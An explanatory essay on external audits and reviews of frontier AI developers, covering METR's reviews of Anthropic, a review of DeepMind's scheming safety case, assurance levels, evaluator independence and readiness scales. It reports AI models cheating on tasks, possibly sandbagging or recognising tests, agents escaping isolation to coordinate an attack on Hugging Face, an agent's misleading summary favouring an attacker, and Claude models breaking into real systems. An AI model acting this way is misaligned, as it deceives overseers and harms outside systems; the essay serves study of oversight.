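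In its March review, METR raised two main objections. The first concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to find dangerous goals. METR thought Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial scenarios as tests, and it knew of several mildly misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed. For example, it had found the model cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

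The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch an emerging dangerous capability. METR still accepted the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Private answers settled some smaller disputes. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those tasks. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Without that exchange, METR might have overestimated the problem, and the public wouldn't have known that the scan was incomplete.

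### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

The survey was also at the centre of the May review. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to distinguish between models, so the company relied mainly on employees' judgement. Its argument had three steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and isn't close to doing so.
2. AI research gives an early indication of what a model can do in other fields.
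3. The risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research in any field is therefore very low.

METR objected to every step. It thought Anthropic was probably right about the second but had given no argument for it. Evidence comparing models with experts in fields such as biology or cybersecurity might have supplied one. METR's objection to the third was that AI doesn't need to automate research fully to speed it up dangerously. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become much faster even if people still chose the overall direction.

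The most detailed criticisms concerned the first step, the survey, which asked employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would both have chosen it. Even a unanimous result would therefore have been weak evidence that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

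Three of the 16 employees initially answered that replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Asking only the employees with worrying answers to reconsider makes the result look safer, even if everyone is sincere, because nobody asks the other eleven whether they were too optimistic about safety. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by following up with all 16.

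The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title referred to the capability threshold that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees can judge such questions accurately, because developers in its earlier experiments had misjudged how AI affected their own work.

Anthropic's report said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Fifteen had given a chance below 50%, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR rated this a significant issue in its original review, but removed the issue from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review, which assesses the report as METR received it.

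METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, mostly because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research independently in key fields. The model had also been public for months, and no one had credibly reported that it had automated one of those fields. Anthropic's private information, including examples of the model's mistakes, added meaningful evidence, but METR needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low. If METR had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

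A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is poor. Suppose the payment company writes that its agent is safe because 16 engineers each thought a serious failure less than 50% likely. Six months later, the bank's records show no unapproved payments. The agent was probably fairly safe, but the survey didn't establish that, and the good outcome doesn't prove that the company's surveys work.

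The distinction matters most for release decisions. Months of uneventful public use can't help a company decide whether to release a model, because they come after the decision. A weak method can also be right about one model and wrong about a stronger one, for which "unlikely" might mean 40% instead of 1%. METR's review explicitly excludes Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

METR's severity ratings are also not necessarily praise for the evidence. METR listed no "critical" issues, meaning issues severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion. But it wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers hadn't been good enough.

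Outside review of such reports isn't automatic. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, had the power to request an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report but hadn't used it.

### Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the skills to cause severe harm even if its intentions are bad. It did not argue that the model's intentions are good, which would be very hard to show.

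The argument has two main premises. The first is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and where it is running). The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

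They reached different verdicts on narrow and broad versions of the claims about the model's skills:

| Skill | Narrow claim, with moderate support | Broad claim, with weak support |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | The model lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment |
| Situational awareness | Current models don't reliably show the specific behaviours that DeepMind tested for | Current models lack the basic awareness that would matter in deployment |

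The reviewers reached these verdicts by considering how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They published no numbers in their main findings because any estimates would have been highly subjective, but made-up numbers can show how the gap arises. Suppose a model without the skill fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model that can usually do these particular tasks fails 10% of the time. Failure is then 9.5 times as likely for a model without the skill, which is good evidence for the narrow claim.

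Suppose another model becomes stealthy only with the tools and accumulated context it would have in deployment. Without them, it might fail the tests 70% of the time. A model that lacks the skill altogether would be only about 1.4 times as likely to fail, so the test results would hardly help distinguish the two. Repeating the tests wouldn't help much either.

Barrett and colleagues give several reasons why the results might not carry over to deployment:

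- DeepMind didn't specify whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
- The model might have deliberately done badly on the tests, and DeepMind hadn't ruled this out.
- The situational awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested.
- "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain products that billions of people use.

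The reviewers also challenged the premise that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. As counterexamples, Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents in which ordinary controls let a harmful change through even though nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

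DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers set the threshold at $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Only the CrowdStrike example clearly meets it, since Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both incidents were also accidents, so they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, but not how often a model trying to cause harm could find such a change and get it approved. Still, one valid counterexample refutes a claim that severe harm is impossible without exceptional stealth.

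Even a well-supported case would have been valid only briefly. DeepMind applied it to the model's immediate successors for up to four months. During that time, the company would be trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because these abilities make them more useful. The case thus depends on the models lacking skills that the developer has commercial reasons to build. Barrett and colleagues wanted the case to specify which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

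The review has limitations of its own. The reviewers deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of developers who write their own safety cases. This is a good way to find flaws but not to judge how serious they are overall. For some of the six, it was their first work on a safety case. They also lacked documents such as a full risk assessment and a description of the deployed system, and couldn't tell whether DeepMind had them. METR could often settle such questions by asking Anthropic. (The proposed AI Assurance Levels grade outside audits from limited to very high assurance.)

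It was also unclear what the safety case was for. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests the case may have informed the decision to deploy the model. But DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, which fits a research project better. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it only as research, some of the missing documents are much easier to excuse, but nobody should cite the case as showing that the model was safe to deploy.

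Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument along with its tests, and attributed the gaps more to the state of the field than to the company. DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply, so we don't know which criticisms it accepts.

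## Access, independence and follow-up in outside checks

The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company, whereas METR could read Anthropic's unredacted reports and question its staff. Both reviews count as external validation, but a reader given only that label can't tell how much the reviewers could see, who set the terms of their work, or whether the company fixed the problems they found.

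### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much readers can rely on an outside audit of an AI company. The levels grade the audit, not the company, so a very thorough audit could find that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditors do |
|---|---|---|---|
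| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API (the interface that other software uses), the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents | Run their own tests for dangerous abilities, try some attacks, ask key staff who is responsible for what |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeat a sample of the company's tests, attack the safeguards at length, check that customers get the audited model |
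| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, the right to examine any system or decision | Monitor models and computing use continuously, review major decisions as the company makes them |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, full access for several independently chosen teams | Inspect sites without warning, test hardware for tampering, offer bounties to whistleblowers |

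The levels also differ in the mistakes that would escape the auditors. The example conclusions below paraphrase those in the proposal.

| Level | Would probably detect | Could miss | Example conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, anything the company hides | In three weeks of API testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
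| AAL-2 | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, policies that staff don't follow | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | We reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above the agreed size |
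| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

An AAL-1 auditor of the payment company could try to get a $150 invoice past the approval step in version 2.3, but would have to take the company's word that customers run that version. An AAL-2 auditor would check that. An AAL-3 auditor might also discover that the company pays its own suppliers with an internal version that has no approval step. An AAL-4 audit is for readers who suspect the company would forge its logs.

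The internal version is an example of what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. Another example is an audit that covers a company's well-protected public product but not its poorly protected model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditors tested.

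The two lower levels can catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch fraud. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are representative. I think those assumptions are reasonable for most purposes, and financial auditors also work from samples. They would be a poor basis for a treaty between rival governments, one of the uses Brundage and colleagues have in mind for AAL-4.

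The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of highly capable general-purpose AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some contributors work for METR and other evaluators, which could gain from wider auditing but also have the most experience of it.

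In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect company secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The middle of the year has passed, and nobody appears to have published a completed AAL-2 audit. Miles Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute, which he founded to promote such audits, had plans for pilots when it started. Some of METR's work has had features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and access to unreleased models. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists two exercises, at Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October, in which testers spent three weeks attacking a company's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents. Both found new vulnerabilities. But each covered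 one part of one company's defences, while an AAL-2 audit would cover company practices more broadly.

### Time, people and secrets

Auditors may formally have wide access but be unable to use it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. An employee can explain in a minute which of forty test logs matters.

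Evaluators are often short of time as well. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the company's Astra model before release. It got four and narrowed its assessment to fit, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

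Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or have them stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

Other industries already have ways to share secrets safely. A company considering buying another, for example, may send a "clean team" that can read confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as having auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices. Secure computing hardware could let auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a version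 of this, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

An auditor's identity can also affect the results. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the task the same. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Krywko reports that older models sometimes mentioned recognising the person in their written reasoning, but newer models no longer do so in their visible reasoning. An auditor who always logs in under her own name might therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

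### Who pays and who chooses

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them. The developers ran 68% themselves. A few outside evaluators appear repeatedly across different developers, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be other financial ties.

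METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments. It relies on donations, and in August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, and it has acknowledged that this and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Few evaluators disclose this much, and those that disclose less may have just as many ties.

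In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to employees'. Accenture also has a business partnership with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. According to NPR, neither company addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release.

California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful if they want companies to let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the situation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund,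 an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

A common fund would solve only part of the problem. If the payment company still picked its own laboratory, the laboratory would have a reason to please it, even if the fund paid. Someone else would have to choose the laboratory, or the company would have to admit several on equal terms. More than 200 researchers and evaluators made a similar request in September 2026, asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as internal safety staff and to use evaluators who keep full editorial control.

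Complete separation may be impossible for now. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Some critics worry less about evaluators' ties to companies than about their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters have long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for being close to the movement.

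### Who decides what the public sees

METR published three reports in 2026 under different conditions. The first examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge. The second covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the third how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

| | Four companies' internal agents | OpenAI incident | Anthropic's pace of improvement |
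|---|---|---|---|
| When METR worked on it | 16 February to 16 March | Six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August | 12 August to 29 October |
| What the company could remove | Its own non-public information | Any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | Non-public information |
| How METR described the redactions | Nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted | Nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted | Most of the evidence it considered most useful |

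METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was produced under the most independent terms METR had obtained up to then. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its results looked bad, readers wouldn't know. METR also left some redactions unmentioned because it didn't consider them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR wrote that its need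 for good working relationships influenced these choices but that it stood by its conclusions.

### The investigation at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

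OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official start as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. The investigation covered only seven questions and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

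Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model that was most involved, so the investigators couldn't run experiments on it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. Some critics also argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and would decide whether to invite METR again.

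Another objection was to the use of OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, including a model that had taken part in the incident. METR itself found that an AI agent's account of one attacker's deception was substantially misleading because it did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious. METR had no specific evidence that the agent did this on purpose, but the error favoured the attacker. Three people could not have read over a thousand very long transcripts themselves in six days.

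In OpenAI's defence, it had planned a two-day visit and extended it twice, partly to address gaps that METR had pointed out in the data. The extra time allowed the investigators to correct at least one mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, referred to a stage of a group project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

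OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, allowing 30 in the public version of METR's report, while the private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased others, so readers lost the exact words but not necessarily the substance. METR also admitted that it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected what it wrote and redacted.

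I think the label "independent" is defensible for the seven questions. METR examined the evidence itself and took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The report is good evidence of how the agents cooperated in July, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem, because METR didn't examine the fixes.

### More access, fewer published details

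In the autumn, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

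Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, but he also wrote, "We redacted a lot." In an explanation reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. This is a serious reason to redact, and it will often apply to the most informative evidence. An evaluator with deeper access sees more secrets, so it may publish a smaller share of the evidence it relied on.

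Anthropic plans to keep a right to redact under its new arrangement for embedded evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects political and commercial considerations to decide what gets redacted. She also considers embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors who share an office with staff may become reluctant to criticise them.

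Readers can't settle this dispute from a redacted report. One remedy is to let someone other than the company and the auditor read the full version. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards and, in some cases, regulators receive unredacted reports while the public gets a summary. At AAL-3, an oversight body could also inspect the audit itself.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents

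METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The terms Anthropic announced in September are broader than OpenAI's were. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

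As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included no results from the investigation. It did include the November report on Anthropic's pace of improvement, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that this is a separate project. The original eight weeks had probably ended by then, so METR may have needed an extension or more time to write up its findings. Until METR publishes them, the public account of why the models acted as they did comes from Anthropic. An agreement to investigate is evidence of access, but it does not validate that account.

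### What outsiders can't replace

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems and development processes in depth (*Third-Party Assessments*, 2025). Outsiders can contribute different methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh view.

Outside assessors can confirm a developer's results, test its claims with other methods, or supplement its staff, for example by designing a biology test that nobody at the company has the expertise to write. The forum notes that this last kind of work is less about evaluating safety claims, so it may be valuable even if it does little to check them.

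Advocates of auditing can accept nearly all of this. Even AAL-2 auditors use the company's documents to plan their work. They disagree with the forum about who decides when an outside check takes place and how deep it goes. The forum describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, which leaves the decision with the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and adjust the scope when they find a problem.

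### Whether companies respond

An outside check reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for evidence that companies had responded to evaluations by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It covers reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and narrows their findings in stages:

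| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about leading AI models, from 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings from empirical work, about an identifiable model or developer, that might be a credible hazard by developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a qualifying public response | 154 |

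The headline figure of 86% is 154 out of 179. It does not mean that companies ignored 86% of everything evaluators told them.

To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation in proportion to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly with explicit attribution. Suppose a university reports that the payment agent skips the approval step whenever an invoice includes the words "pre-approved by head office". The company might react in any of these ways:

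- It announces that version 2.4 ignores such wording and credits the university. This counts as a response.
- It makes the same change but describes it only as "security improvements". This doesn't count.
- It fixes the fault and tells only the university. This doesn't count either.
- It does nothing, which the study would code in the same way as the two quiet fixes.

The 154 findings include, in unknown proportions, some that companies didn't respond to, some they fixed without saying so, and perhaps some they didn't agree were problems. Companies sometimes have good reasons to be vague, since a detailed description of a fix can help attackers find customers who haven't installed it. But for most of the serious findings, an outsider deciding whether to trust a model has no specific public record that the company dealt with them.

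The opposite error is also possible, because a company can publish a fix that doesn't work. The best follow-up for the payment agent would be for the university to test version 2.4 with its original invoices and some new variations.

The Belfer study found documented uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. It recommends formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

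### What state laws require

Most outside checks of AI companies are voluntary, including those that six companies promised in the White House accord. Of Illinois, New York and California, only Illinois has a law requiring regular independent audits of large AI developers.

| Law | Duty concerning audits | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must have an independent third-party audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication | Law takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
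| New York RAISE Act | None. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | None. Large developers must publish frameworks and report incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state agency must convene groups to write standards for auditors, and only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits | Governor signed both in September 2026 |

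*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the 2028 date and describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California's two new laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that Virginia has ordered a study on licensing auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

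California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. Without a definition, three weeks of API testing and six months of interviews and log checks could both pass for an "annual independent audit".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that legal mandates are needed because companies now have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations facing a legal requirement are more likely to do the minimum, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. A mandate could therefore give auditors access to companies that would have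 refused them, but make companies that had invited them less interested in their findings.

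## Readiness scales and what they leave out

AI Assurance Levels grade an audit by how much the auditors could see. Much older engineering scales grade the technology itself, from a bare idea to something people use every day. If a sales page put "readiness level 8" beside the payment agent's approval step, the label would mostly indicate where somebody had tested the step, but many buyers would probably take it as a statement about safety.

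### From an idea to routine use

NASA started developing technology readiness levels in the 1970s and settled on the present nine in the 1990s, according to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). The US Air Force and the European Space Agency also use them, and the European Commission has a slightly adapted version. A technology moves up the levels as people test it in conditions closer to real use. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) groups the levels by test environment, as in the first column below. The last column applies them to the payment agent.

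| Environment | Level | What someone has done | The approval step at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1 | Observed the basic principles | A paper explains how software could hold a payment until a person approves it |
| Laboratory | 2 | Formulated a concept | The company sketches an approval step for its agent |
| Laboratory | 3 | Shown by experiment that separate elements can work | A script holds one made-up payment |
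| Laboratory | 4 | Made the basic parts work together | The script, the agent and an approval database run on a developer's computer |
| Simulation | 5 | Tested the parts with realistic supporting elements | The step runs against a copy of a bank's payment system |
| Simulation | 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions | A nearly complete version handles a customer's old invoices in that copy |
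| Real use | 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the real setting | Three customers try it with real money |
| Real use | 8 | Completed the final system and shown that it meets its requirements | Version 2.3 passes all its release tests |
| Real use | 9 | Proven the final system in operation | Customers have used version 2.3 for months, and the step has worked |

No level sets a maximum failure rate. At level 9, NASA wants documented results from operation showing that the system meets its requirements, but somebody has to write those requirements. If the payment company required its step to stop only 90% of unapproved payments, the step could reach level 9 while letting 10% through.

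### Immature technology and late, expensive weapons

The best-known evidence that readiness levels predict anything comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) examined 23 technologies from six companies and five weapon programmes. GAO asked the managers of each technology what level it had reached when it entered a product or programme, and compared the answers with what happened next. It gives figures for four products:

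| Product | Levels of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition, a self-guiding anti-tank weapon | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8, 8 | None | None |

Programmes whose key technologies started at levels 6 to 8 met their targets for cost, schedule and performance, or were on course to meet them. Those that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had significant overruns. A plausible reason is that a team starting with an unfinished sensor has to develop it while designing the weapon around it, so any problem with the sensor delays the weapon.

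It is much harder to tell how much of the overruns immaturity caused. GAO chose companies known for developing advanced products quickly, and weapon programmes both with and without problems, rather than a random sample. The managers rated their own technologies after they knew how things had turned out. The ten technologies in the first two rows belong to only two programmes, so they are closer to two observations than to ten. The military ratings are for maturity at programme launch, which comes earlier in development than the launch of a commercial product, so some of the gap in levels probably reflects the timing.

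GAO itself warns that changes to the Comanche's scope, funding and pace also raised its cost. The helicopter's performance requirements were inflexible and could only be met with advanced sensors and electronics. Such requirements could force a programme to accept immature technology and also make the rest of the work harder. Immature technology and difficult development would then occur together even if the immaturity itself did little damage.

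GAO later reported similar findings. A review of major weapon programmes found that certain practices for gathering knowledge before key decisions correlated with better cost and schedule results. In 2025, GAO reported that some fast-track programmes had started with immature technologies and taken a long time to develop. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* recommends that such programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Department of Defense agreed.

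GAO measured cost and delay rather than harm, which is the main limitation for safety claims. The payment company could finish its approval step on time and on budget, and the step could still let the office chairs through in instalments.

### A version for machine learning

Software that learns from data can work well at launch and then get worse as the data change, often without anyone noticing. In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted NASA's scale to address this problem. Their levels run from 0, which is mostly reading and mathematics, to 9, where a deployed system is monitored for changes in its data and performance. Level 4 is the first to require real data from the intended use, and at level 5 the research team starts handing the work to product developers.

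Each level ends with a review, where a panel either moves the technology to the next level or gives the team a list of unfinished work. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team. Engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. A project can start above level 0, for example if it uses an existing model, but it can't skip levels after that.

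Each technology also gets a card that lists its level, owners, reviewers, data, known weaknesses and intended use. Lavin and colleagues show one for a tool that helps pathologists inspect brain tissue. The card lists the tool at level 4, with an accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. It also includes warnings that a change of imaging equipment requires retraining the whole model, and that nobody has validated the tool for other diseases. Those warnings would be more useful than the level to a hospital with different imaging equipment.

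Technologies can also move down the scale, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback and regard as normal. One of their examples is a NASA project that finds meteors in footage from hundreds of cameras. The project had reached level 8 when the team tried a method of learning from unlabelled recordings. The method looked promising but needed more work, so the team sent the method back to level 7 for the next version and continued with the rest of the project.

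### Parts at levels 8, 7 and 4

Most systems have several parts, and Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, an early version of the machine-learning scale, give the whole system the level of its least mature part. Suppose the payment company has noticed the instalment problem and added a third part to its safeguard. On NASA's scale, the parts are at these levels:

| Part | What it does | Level |
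|---|---|---|
| Threshold check | Ordinary code that holds any payment above $100 | 8 |
| Approval messages | Send each request to the right manager and wait for an answer | 7 |
| Instalment detector | An AI model that recognises when several small payments belong to one purchase | 4 |

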